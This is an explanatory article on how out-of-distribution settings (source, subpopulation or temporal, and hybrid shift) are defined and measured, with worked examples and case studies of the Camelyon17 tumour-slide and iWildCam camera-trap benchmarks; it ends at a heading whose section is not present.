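# Source shift, temporal shift and hybrid shift: how the settings of out-of-distribution generalisation are told apart

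## Domains, mixture weights and the three settings

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to work well on data that differ from the data it was trained on. In supervised learning, a model is trained on examples of inputs x with their correct labels y and then predicts the labels of new inputs. The standard theory assumes that the examples and the new inputs come from the same probability distribution. Real applications often break that assumption, as when a hospital installs a tumour classifier trained on other hospitals' slides, or an ecologist runs a species classifier on photographs from a newly placed camera. Researchers call the difference between training and test data a distribution shift, and it usually reduces accuracy.

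No training method can protect a model against every possible shift, so research deals mostly with shifts that have some known structure. Researchers usually divide the data by origin, such as hospital, camera, region or year. Test data may then come from sources absent from the training data, from the training sources in different proportions, or from a combination of the two. Researchers treat these as three settings and train and score models differently in each.

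### The mixture model

The formal version in general use comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. They treat all the data in a problem as a mixture of domains. A domain d is a labelled part of the data with its own fixed distribution P_d over inputs, labels and the domain's own name. A dataset takes a share q_d, the mixture weight, from each domain, and the shares sum to one. Training and test data then differ only in their weights:

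P_train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d

The model's main assumption is that P_d is the same in both lines. Slides from hospital 3 follow the same distribution in training and testing; only the hospital's share can change. The training domains are those with q_d^train above zero, and the test domains are those with q_d^test above zero. (The WILDS text has a misprint here that defines both sets by q_d^test, which would make them identical.) During training, the algorithm is given the domain of every example. At test time, the model receives either the input alone or the input with its domain, depending on the application.

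The mathematics doesn't determine what counts as a domain, so researchers have to decide. Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, argue that even a hospital may be the wrong unit. Tumour slides vary because of differences in patients, staining and image acquisition, and different hospitals can share these conditions. They assume instead that every hospital, seen or unseen, is a mixture of a few hidden "elementary" distributions. If they are right, slides from a new hospital come from the same elementary distributions, mixed in different proportions.

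### Three settings and two forms of hybrid

In domain generalisation, or source shift, no test domain occurs in training, so the sets of training and test domains are disjoint (D_train ∩ D_test = ∅). Koh and colleagues add that the domains are typically similar to each other, since the task would otherwise be hopeless. The formula does not include this assumption of similarity.

In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training (D_test ⊆ D_train), but the weights differ. The test set can even consist entirely of one small group. This case matters most in practice, because a model can perform very well on average and still perform badly on that group.

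Hybrid settings combine the two, and here the benchmark offers examples in place of a formula. Two rather different situations go by the name.

One is partial overlap on a single index. If the domains are hospitals, for example, the test set contains some hospitals from training and some new ones, so the set of test domains is neither disjoint from the set of training domains nor contained in it.

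The other kind of hybrid shift involves two attributes, one with new values and one with known values. In the satellite-image dataset of WILDS, each domain is a pair made up of the year of the image and its region of the world. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, while the same five regions appear in both. The dataset is a hybrid only if we treat year and region as separate attributes. If we treat each pair as a single domain, the dataset is a plain case of domain generalisation, because no test pair, such as "Africa, 2016" or "Europe, 2016", appears in training.

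Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, deliberately create this second form by taking images annotated with several attributes, such as shape, colour and size, and imposing a different shift on each attribute. They also find such combinations in datasets that others classify under a single type of shift. The WILDS camera-trap data are officially classified as domain generalisation because the test cameras are new. Jeon and colleagues point out that the number of images per species is also uneven, so the proportions shift as well as the cameras.

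The experiments covered 26 algorithms and 168 pairs of training and test sets, with more than 100,000 trained models. Combined shifts generally reduced performance more than single ones, but when one component shift was much harder than the others, the easier ones tended to add little. The loss in a hybrid setting therefore cannot be split into a part for the new domains and a part for the changed proportions.

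### The names

The vocabulary is unsettled, and the same phrase can have opposite meanings in two papers. Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, adopted the mixture model for tabular data and renamed the settings source shift, temporal shift and hybrid shift. He illustrates them with weather forecasting. Source shift uses sensors on houses in several climate zones, and the aim is to generalise across zones. Temporal shift uses one sensor on one house, and the aim is to cope with temperature changes through the year. Hybrid shift uses sensors in many zones over a whole year. "Temporal shift" is an awkward name for subpopulation shift, which formally requires every test domain to have occurred in training, because whether a later date meets that condition depends on how one divides up time.

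Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, used "subpopulation shift" to mean testing on subpopulations that were absent from training. They grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, into broader classes and divided the original classes within each between training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, then be tested on Dalmatians. This is domain generalisation in the terms of WILDS. Standard models lost more than 30% in accuracy in most cases, while human annotators lost only a little.

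Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, used the same mixture formula as WILDS, with groups in place of domains, but extended the term "subpopulation shift" to include attributes with no training data. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, avoided the term and distinguished "low-data drift", where some attribute values are rare in training, from "unseen data shift", where they are missing. In theoretical work, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, call a test distribution an interpolation if it is a mixture of the training domains, and treat extrapolation as going beyond those mixtures.

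| Work | Domains absent from training | Known domains in new proportions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | domain generalization | subpopulation shift | hybrid setting |
| Kolesnikov | source shift | temporal shift | hybrid shift |
| Santurkar and colleagues | subpopulation shift | milder subpopulation shift | no name |
| Wiles and colleagues | unseen data shift | low-data drift | no name |
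| Jeon and colleagues | unseen data shift | low data drift | concurrent distribution shift |
| Yang and colleagues | attribute generalization | attribute imbalance, class imbalance | no name |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | extrapolation | interpolation, group shift | no name |

The columns match only roughly. In the "unseen data shift" of Wiles and colleagues, red shapes may be missing from training, but the test set contains every colour in equal numbers. The training and test colours therefore partly overlap, which makes this a hybrid under the WILDS definitions.

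Domain generalisation and the idea of changing proportions both predate the benchmarks. Föll and colleagues trace domain generalisation to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues. The idea of changing proportions is older. In the opening chapter of the edited volume *Dataset shift in machine learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009), Amos Storkey used the term "source component shift" for cases where the data come from several sources, each with its own characteristics, and the sources contribute in different proportions to training and test. An earlier paper by Storkey and Sugiyama, *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, also used mixtures to address the difference between training and test data.

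### A worked example

A trained model might err on 5% of cases in domain A, 10% in B and 40% in C. If 90% of its training data came from A, 10% from B and none from C, its average error on new data with the same proportions would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%.

| Test weights for A, B, C | Setting | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | no shift | 5.5% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | subpopulation shift | 7.5% |
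| 0, 0, 1 | domain generalisation | 40% |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | hybrid (partial overlap) | 10.75% |

The average error rises from 5.5% to 7.5% only because B now counts for more. The model's error is still 5% in A and 10% in B, so anyone who had measured both during development could have predicted the new average exactly. Nothing in the training data, however, reveals the 40% error in C. The hybrid case largely hides this failure because C supplies only a tenth of the test data, so the average error of 10.75% looks only moderately bad even though C accounts for 4 of those points.

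Suppose C now gets a training weight of 0.001, taken from A, so that ten examples in a training set of 10,000 come from C. C is then a training domain, so the test on C alone changes from domain generalisation to subpopulation shift, and the hybrid test also becomes subpopulation shift. The practical problem hardly changes, because ten examples will probably teach the model very little about C, and its error there will stay near 40%.

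The definitions depend on whether a domain's weight is exactly zero, but the difficulty depends on how much the model can learn about that domain, which varies by degrees. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge this by treating unseen data shift as the special case of low-data drift in which the small probability is zero. Koh and colleagues also acknowledge that a test domain may appear so rarely in training that neither label fits exactly.

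A method that counts rare examples more heavily can be used when the training data contains ten examples from C, but not when it contains none. Even with ten, each would have to count about 500 times to bring C up to a third of the effective training data, and a flexible model might memorise them.

### Average error and worst-group error

Researchers usually aim for low average error on new domains and for low error in the worst group on known ones. The practice for known domains has a mathematical basis. Write R_d for the model's error in domain d. Its error on any mixture is the weighted average Σ_d q_d R_d, which can never exceed the largest R_d. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) state in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the worst error over all possible mixtures of the groups therefore equals the error in the worst group. In the example, no combination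 of A and B can push the error above 10%. Reducing the error in B to 8% lowers this limit to 8% for every future mixture, provided that the error in A stays below 8%, and nobody has to forecast the proportions. Where the groups are demographic, the worst-group score also measures whether the model serves everyone, which people care about for its own sake.

When the test domains are new, there is no complete list of domains over which to take a maximum. Three test hospitals stand in for all the hospitals that might later use the model, and their average error is a reasonable estimate of the error at the next one. The worst error depends heavily on which three hospitals were picked, and there is no reason to expect an adversary to choose the next one. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the related complaint that the field's emphasis on worst cases is often unnecessarily conservative.

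Still, this division of goals is a convention. The thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) describes subpopulation shift as a special case of domain generalisation in which the possible test domains are mixtures of the training domains, and says the crucial difference is the switch from average to worst-case performance. But in several theoretical papers on domain generalisation, the goal is also to minimise the worst error over all the domains that might occur. Yang and colleagues found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures, including precision in the worst class (the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct).

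### What worst-case training can and cannot cover

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples, so a domain with weight 0.9 has nine times the influence of a domain with weight 0.1. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever training group currently has the highest loss. This amounts to minimising the worst loss over all mixtures of the training groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the highest of them.

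The guarantee concerns the true error in each group, but training measures only the error on the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues showed that the two can differ widely, using tasks that included telling blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group on this task, although ERM averaged 94.8%. The networks were large enough to fit practically every training photograph, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups and there was nothing left for the worst-group objective to correct. With a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevented the perfect fit, Group DRO rose to 86.7% in the worst group, while its average accuracy fell by about one point. ERM with the same penalty reached 37.8% in the worst group. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, concludes that reweighting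 examples usually does not work as expected under distribution shift.

Training on A and B can bound the error on any mixture of the two, but not the error on C, which lies outside those mixtures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) states that generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible, so every method must assume some set of possible test domains. It proposes enlarging the set of mixtures by allowing weights slightly below zero. With a weight of −0.5 on A and 1.5 on B, the error to guard against becomes 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5%, which is higher than any real mixture could produce. This assumes that future shifts will go in the same directions as the differences among the training domains, only further. If C differs from A in some way that B does not, the enlarged set misses it, and 12.5% is far below the 40% error on C. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved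 that generalising well over all such extended combinations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. They suggest that modelling domain generalisation may need additional assumptions.

Invariance is the best-known candidate. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues illustrate it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so the classifier learns the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cow and grass varies between domains, while the link between cow and cow shape presumably stays the same. The paper's method, IRM, looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain.

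A small model in the paper shows why Group DRO would not find such features by itself. A quantity X1 causes Y, with noise of variance σ², and Y in turn causes X2, with noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y. The stable rule is to use X1 alone, with coefficient 1. But the best prediction within any one domain gives X1 the coefficient 1/(σ² + 1) and X2 the coefficient σ²/(σ² + 1). At σ² = 10 these are about 0.09 and 0.91, and at σ² = 20 about 0.05 and 0.95. In both training domains, then, the best predictor relies almost entirely on X2, which is an effect of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, minimising the worst error over the training domains leads to the same kind of solution as minimising some weighted average of their errors. No weighting of these two domains removes the reliance on X2. If something then interferes with X2 in a new domain,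 the error has no upper limit.

CORAL assumes instead that features which are similar across domains will also work in every domain, so it penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. *Deep CORAL* (2016) introduced the neural-network version for settings where unlabelled data from the test domain are available during training. Domain generalisation benchmarks apply the same penalty only among the training domains.

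A domain can have a new label without having a new distribution, and the definitions of the settings do not separate the two cases. WILDS counts a domain as unseen if its label has zero training weight, but the bound from worst-case training depends on the domain's distribution. Suppose C is a new hospital whose patients and equipment amount to an even blend of A and B. The model errs there on 7.5% of cases, within the 10% bound, although this is formally domain generalisation. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that much work on several training domains assumes that the unseen domain is a mixture of the known ones, which makes the problem one of distributionally robust optimisation. Knowing that a domain is unseen is therefore not enough to choose a method for it. The choice also depends on whether the domain is a mixture of the known ones, which cannot be checked directly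 without data from it.

Experiments support that picture only in part. In Koh and colleagues' original tests, IRM, CORAL and Group DRO generally failed to beat ERM, and the one clear exception was the dataset with known groups in changed proportions. Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and also found that existing methods helped against some types of shift but not others. But Jeon and colleagues report that a model that improves under one shift tends to improve under the others too, even if it was designed for only one, and that simple image augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) did best overall. These results are probably compatible, because more varied training images may help under almost any shift, whereas a special training objective can help only where its assumption holds.

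### Covariate, label and concept shift

Shifts in any of the three settings can also be classified by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the right label for a given input stays the same. Label shift is a change in the label frequencies, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but presents in the same way. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input now calls for a different prediction.

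The two classifications do not match up one to one, because changing the proportions of the domains can change P(y|x) even when the domains themselves stay the same. Suppose an input is equally common in domains A and B, and the correct answer is "yes" in 20% of cases in A and 80% in B. With the training weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the answer is "yes" in 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26% of cases. With equal weights, it is "yes" in 50%, so a model that receives only the input faces a concept shift. If the model also receives the domain, there is no concept shift, because P(y|x) is fixed within each domain. It therefore matters whether an application supplies the domain at test time.

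*OoD-Bench* (2021) divides distribution shift into two kinds, and this division is still in use. In diversity shift, test inputs come from regions that the training data did not cover. In correlation shift, a misleading association in the training data, such as that between cows and grass, changes or reverses. Most of the datasets in the study showed mainly one kind of shift, and most algorithms performed unequally on the two groups of datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses the same division and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. Correlation shift is not one of the three settings, but it can appear as subpopulation shift when researchers define groups by attribute and label together, as with the blond men in the celebrity photographs.

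### Measuring the gap

The performance drop from a shift is a model's in-distribution performance minus its out-of-distribution performance. Out-of-distribution performance is simply the score on the test data of a model trained on the training data, but in-distribution performance is harder to define. The most common choice, which Koh and colleagues call train-to-train, scores the same model on held-out data from the training distribution. This requires no second model, but the drop then combines two effects, because the test data are unfamiliar to the model and may also be harder for any model.

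This problem arises in a WILDS dataset in which models find wheat heads in photographs of fields. The training images come from Europe and the test images from other parts of the world, including North America. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where the wheat grows more densely, so even a model trained only on dense fields would do worse on them than a model trained on European fields does on European ones. The train-to-train gap would include this difference, even though the shift doesn't cause it.

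The remedy is to hold the test distribution fixed and vary the training data. Ideally one would train a second model entirely on data from the test distribution, but there is seldom enough of it, and Koh and colleagues never used this control. They instead use the mixed-to-test comparison, in which they move some test-distribution data into the training set, keep that set about the same size, and score the model on the remaining test data. On wheat, the model with mixed training reached 63.3% accuracy and the ordinary one 49.6%. Because both were tested on the same kind of images, the density of the fields cannot explain the 13.7-point gap.

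In the worked example, the train-to-train gap for C is 40 − 5.5 = 34.5 points. Suppose a model trained on some C data still errs on 25% of C. Then the mixed-to-test gap is 40 − 25 = 15 points, and the other 19.5 points reflect the difficulty of C itself. A better method for handling shifts might recover the 15 points, but reducing the other 19.5 would require a better model or better measurements.

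The mixed control needs labelled data from the test domains, which people lack in the situations they care about. One model must also fit both distributions, so it may score lower than a model trained only on the test domains, which would understate the gap. Train-to-train is acceptable when there are many domains and they are assigned to training at random, as with several hundred cameras or several thousand code repositories. The training and test domains should then be about equally hard on average, which can't be assumed with five hospitals.

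For subpopulation shift, the usual shortcut is to subtract the average error from the worst-group error. In the example, with A and B only, that gives 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 points. The shortcut is a form of train-to-train and has the same defect. B may have the higher error because it was rare in training, or because its cases are too ambiguous for any model to get right. More data from B would help if the problem is rarity, but would make little difference if it is ambiguity.

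## Tumour slides and camera traps: sources absent from training

Camelyon17-WILDS is about as close to pure source shift as a real dataset gets. The images are small patches from slides of breast cancer patients' lymph-node tissue, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. The domains are five hospitals in the Netherlands. A model is trained on patches from three of them, and the final test uses patches from a hospital absent from training.

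Koh and colleagues built the dataset from 50 slides, ten per hospital, on which pathologists had outlined the tumours. They cut the slides into overlapping patches of 96 × 96 pixels. A patch counts as tumour if its central 32 × 32 square contains at least one tumour pixel.

| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | the same three | the same 30 | 33,560 |
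| Out-of-distribution validation | a fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | a fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Tissue is almost colourless under a microscope, so laboratories dye it before scanning, and the resulting shade depends on the dyes, the protocol and the scanner. Patients also differ between hospitals, but Koh and colleagues regard staining as the main source of variation. They cite Tellez and colleagues (2019), who used the same underlying slides and found that training on copies with altered stain colours could close the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals, so colour probably caused most of it. The benchmark therefore has a separate leaderboard for general-purpose methods, which excludes colour-specific techniques and pretrained models.

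### What one test hospital can show

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch with ten different random seeds, and did the same for three methods designed for distribution shift.

| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
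| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so ERM lost more than half of its advantage over chance at the fifth hospital. Its accuracy there also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so two networks differing only in random seed could easily end up ten points apart. Some runs did well everywhere, but nothing in the training or validation data identified them in advance.

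CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all scored slightly above ERM at the fourth hospital and below it at the fifth. A benchmark with only the fourth hospital would have shown CORAL as a small improvement. At the fifth, CORAL scored almost 11 points below ERM, far more than the noise in an average of ten runs can explain, while Group DRO's two-point deficit could well be chance. Koh and colleagues tuned the penalties in CORAL and IRM on the fourth hospital, which may explain those methods' small lead there.

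Results from a single new hospital prove that a model with 93% accuracy on familiar hospitals can fail elsewhere, but not how often or how badly this usually happens. Ten runs estimate ERM's average accuracy at the fifth hospital to within about two points, but no number of runs at one hospital can measure how much accuracy varies between hospitals. Koh and colleagues also picked the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive, so 70.3% is probably too low as a forecast for the next hospital.

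The 93.2% was measured on patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area. It so reflects how well a model handles new patches from known slides, which is easier than handling new slides from a known hospital. Some of the 22.9-point gap must therefore come from the change of slides and patients rather than the change of hospital. The gap also depends on how one chooses the final model. When Koh and colleagues tuned on the training hospitals instead of the fourth hospital, accuracy was 98.7% in distribution and 65.8% at the fifth hospital, a gap of 32.9 points.

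The mixed-to-test comparison avoids the problem of shared slides. Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into training and tested on the other nine, and accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The slide supplied less than 2% of the training patches. Adding it formally changes the setting from domain generalisation to subpopulation shift, and here, unlike in the earlier example with ten images, it made a large practical difference. The hospital's absence from training accounts for about 12 points of the loss, and probably more, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital.

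### Why the classes are balanced

Koh and colleagues kept nearly all the tumour patches, then drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both in every part of the split. Without this step, the proportion of tumour patches would vary widely, because they are concentrated in a few slides. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, a reliability benchmark for pathology models, calculated that if the Camelyon17 patches were divided by slide, the proportion would range from 0.1% to 83% across the parts.

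Balancing the classes in Camelyon17-WILDS removes label shift. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, contrast label shift with the converse case, in which a disease is equally common in both places but looks different because the imaging equipment differs. Camelyon17-WILDS fits this second case almost exactly. Butler and colleagues add that several components usually shift together in healthcare, so the dataset is simpler than most of the situations it represents.

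Accuracy depends on the balance between tumour and normal patches. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a neural classifier that was 81.1% accurate at the fifth hospital but missed 37.7% of the tumour patches. Since half the patches contain tumour, it must have classified about 99.9% of the normal ones correctly. If only 5% had contained tumour, the same classifier would have been 0.05 × 62.3 + 0.95 × 99.9 = 98.0% accurate while missing the same share of tumour patches. When the classes are balanced at both of two hospitals, accuracy can differ between them only if the model recognises tumour or normal tissue better at one than at the other.

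The balance also removes a shortcut during training. If one hospital had supplied mostly tumour patches, a model could have lowered its loss by recognising that hospital's stain. Because each hospital supplied equal numbers of patches with and without tumour, the hospital alone doesn't predict the label. Other collections lack this balance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections of slides, each source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code perfectly predicts the disease group.

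### Scores since the original benchmark

Results from ordinary training from scratch have not improved. A rerun of the DenseNet-121 baseline in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reached 96.6% on the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out hospitals. The gains have come from a different training objective and from pretraining on pathology images.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed the objective. An ordinary classifier learns P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and can use any feature that happens to predict the label. A generative classifier learns P(x|y), what images of each class look like, and then applies Bayes' rule to get the label. They used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove artificial noise from images. To classify a patch, they add noise to it, have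 the network predict that noise once assuming the label "tumour" and once assuming "normal", and choose the label that gives the smaller error. They argue that such a model cannot rely on a stain artefact alone, because its training requires it to account for the whole image.

On Camelyon17, the generative classifier scored 98.3% in distribution and 90.8% on the new hospital, against 95.2% and 78.3% for ERM. Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch, so extra data cannot explain the advantage, though they call their results on this dataset noisy. They also describe the test hospital as the fourth, which in WILDS is the easier validation hospital, so the 90.8% should be compared with their own ERM score of 78.3%, not the original 70.3%.

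Zheng and colleagues took Phikon, a network pretrained on about 40 million pathology images, left it unchanged, and trained only a small classifier on its features. Their best classifier was a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between a new patch and the training patches and averages over many plausible decision rules. It averaged 97.3% at the fifth hospital over five runs.

| Work and method | Pretraining | Training hospitals | New hospital |
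|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, ERM | none | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, ERM | none | 96.6% | 67.3% |
| Li and colleagues, ERM | none | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| Li and colleagues, generative | none | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, neural classifier | pathology images | not reported | 81.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Gaussian process | pathology images | not reported | 97.3% |

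The gap has therefore shrunk from 22.9 points to 7.5 for the best model trained from scratch. For the Gaussian process it is at most 2.7 points, since no in-distribution score can exceed 100%. These are the best cases, though, and the neural classifier in the table still got almost a fifth of the patches wrong with the same Phikon features. That figure comes from a single run.

Much of the remaining error seems to come from where the cut-off is set. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random normal patch, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off. Zheng and colleagues also tried an approximation to the Gaussian process that needs less computation. Its AUROC at the fifth hospital was 0.994, slightly above the full method's 0.992, but its accuracy was only 84.8% and it missed 30.4% of tumour patches, compared with 3.1% for the full method. Both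 versions ranked the patches almost perfectly, but the approximation gave many tumour patches a probability below one half. A hospital with a modest number of its own labelled patches could probably correct most of these errors by moving the cut-off.

Koyun's benchmark is a broader test because each hospital is used in turn as the new one. For each of eight pretrained networks, Koyun trained a simple linear classifier on the features of one hospital and tested it on each of the others, which gives 20 ordered pairs. The average AUROC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model. The result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the fifth hospital, but the 20 pairs are far from independent tests because they come from only five hospitals.

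### Pathology models still encode the hospital

A model that transfers well can still encode in its features which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in the feature spaces of ten large pathology models. Cancer type outweighed medical centre among the neighbours only for Virchow2, and the features in general clustered more by centre than by tissue or cancer type. According to the summary of this work in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the features of all but one model could predict an image's medical centre with 93–99% accuracy. Classification errors tended to arise from images of another class from the same centre.

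A later benchmark, PathoROB, scores this from 0 to 1. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, with Camelyon slides among its three datasets. Its robustness index is SO / (SO + OS), where SO is the number of neighbour pairs of the same class from different centres and OS is the number of different classes from the same centre. For example, 60 SO pairs and 40 OS pairs give 0.6. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 models, and reports that standardising the stains and correcting the features together did not eliminate the performance drops between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different measure on 20 models and finds nearly the same ranking on each of three datasets, so robustness seems to depend largely on the model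 rather than the particular slides.

Fine-tuning can reduce the hospital's influence considerably. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes training on images of the same tissue under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. The training pulls together the features of matching locations and pushes apart those of different locations. The robustness index rose in all seven models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2, and most models levelled off near 0.9. The researchers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, which probably inflates these numbers a little. More importantly, when images were classified by their nearest neighbours, accuracy on the same benchmark changed by no more than half a percentage point on average.

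Features can evidently encode the hospital without doing much harm, as long as the hospital does not help a classifier predict the training labels. The balanced classes of Camelyon17-WILDS ensure that it doesn't. In a collection where hospital and diagnosis are correlated, a classifier built on the same features might well use the hospital, and a near-perfect score on Camelyon17 is weak evidence that it would not.

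### New cameras bring new species frequencies

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The iWildCam dataset in WILDS contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries. The task is to identify the species in each photograph from 182 classes, including an "empty" class that covers about a third of the images. Each camera is a domain. Koh and colleagues assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing, and also held back photographs that the training cameras took on other days.

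The main score is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines precision (what share of the model's identifications are right) with recall (what share of the animals it finds). Macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. ERM scored 47.0 on the training cameras and 31.0 on new ones. Its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that performance dropped mostly on the rarer species. On the new cameras, CORAL had a macro F1 of 32.8, Group DRO 23.9 and IRM 15.1.

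Part of the difficulty is the background. A fixed camera photographs the same scene thousands of times, and as *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) explains in a review of earlier work, models learn to exploit that scene. A new camera also records a different mix of species. Judging by shape alone, a blurred photograph might be twice as likely to show species A as species B. If B is nine times as common as A in the training data, the odds are 9 to 2 in favour of B, and a well-trained model predicts B. At a new camera where the two are equally common, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of A, so the best prediction changes even though the animals look the same.

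Koh and colleagues' results show some evidence of this. ERM was less accurate on the 32 validation cameras than on the 48 test cameras (62.7% against 71.6%), but its macro F1 was higher (37.4 against 31.0). Koh and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the share of empty images and to which species appear. New backgrounds alone would be unlikely to produce such a reversal.

iWildCam still counts as domain generalisation, since the definition allows a new domain to bring new label frequencies along with a new appearance. In Camelyon17 only deliberate sampling prevented this. Nor is there an easy correction. Koh and colleagues tried weighting the training data so that every species counted equally, and macro F1 on new cameras fell to 26.2. Equal frequencies are no closer to those of a particular new camera than the original ones need be.

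In the extreme case, the new place has species that were not among the model's training classes. *WildIng* (2026), which studies transfer between geographical regions, allows for this by defining the two regions' sets of species so that they may overlap or may be entirely different. Koh and colleagues removed test images of any species absent from training, so in iWildCam species frequencies differ between training and test, but the test set has no new species.

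### Many cameras against few hospitals

For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues report only a train-to-train gap, on the grounds that there are many cameras and they were assigned at random. If difficulty varied between cameras with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 48 randomly chosen cameras with equal numbers of images would typically differ from the population average by about 3 points, because easy and hard cameras largely cancel out. For a single hospital drawn from an equally varied population, the typical difference would be 20 points.

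The cancelling is incomplete in practice. Cameras contributed between one and 8,494 images each, with a median of 194, so a few of them strongly influence the result. Macro F1 differed by 6.4 points between the two random sets of unseen cameras, although tuning on one of them may have added to the difference. A gap of 16 points is too large to be explained by which cameras happened to be drawn, but its size is uncertain by several points. Koh and colleagues recommend a mixed-to-test comparison for future work.

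*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) addresses some of these problems by testing a species classifier on three public collections that contributed no images to its training. It caps each species at 1,000 images per collection, a partial version of the balancing in Camelyon17. It calculates the margin of error by resampling whole camera sites, or whole bursts of images where the site is unknown, because a hundred photographs from one camera are much less informative than a hundred from different places. The Camelyon17 test set comes from a single hospital, so resampling it by hospital would leave only one unit to draw from.

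Recent scores on iWildCam-WILDS are scarce, so progress on it can't be compared with progress on Camelyon17. Work on other collections suggests that the problem is still open. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time images from Japan, treats the loss of accuracy at new locations as a central challenge. *Standing on Open Shoulders* cites an evaluation of existing software on users' own photographs, which found low to moderate recall for individual species and concluded that most users would still have to check the predictions. It also cites a large comparison in which using a separate detector to crop out the animal before classifying it improved macro F1 by around 25%. Cropping removes much of the background but does not change how often each species appears.

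*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that treating camera traps as a problem of generalising to new places does not match what ecologists and conservation workers need, and it studies long-term deployments instead. Someone who runs the same cameras for years can label early photographs from each one, and then mainly needs a model that still works there the following season.

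## Online comments and product reviews: known groups and new people

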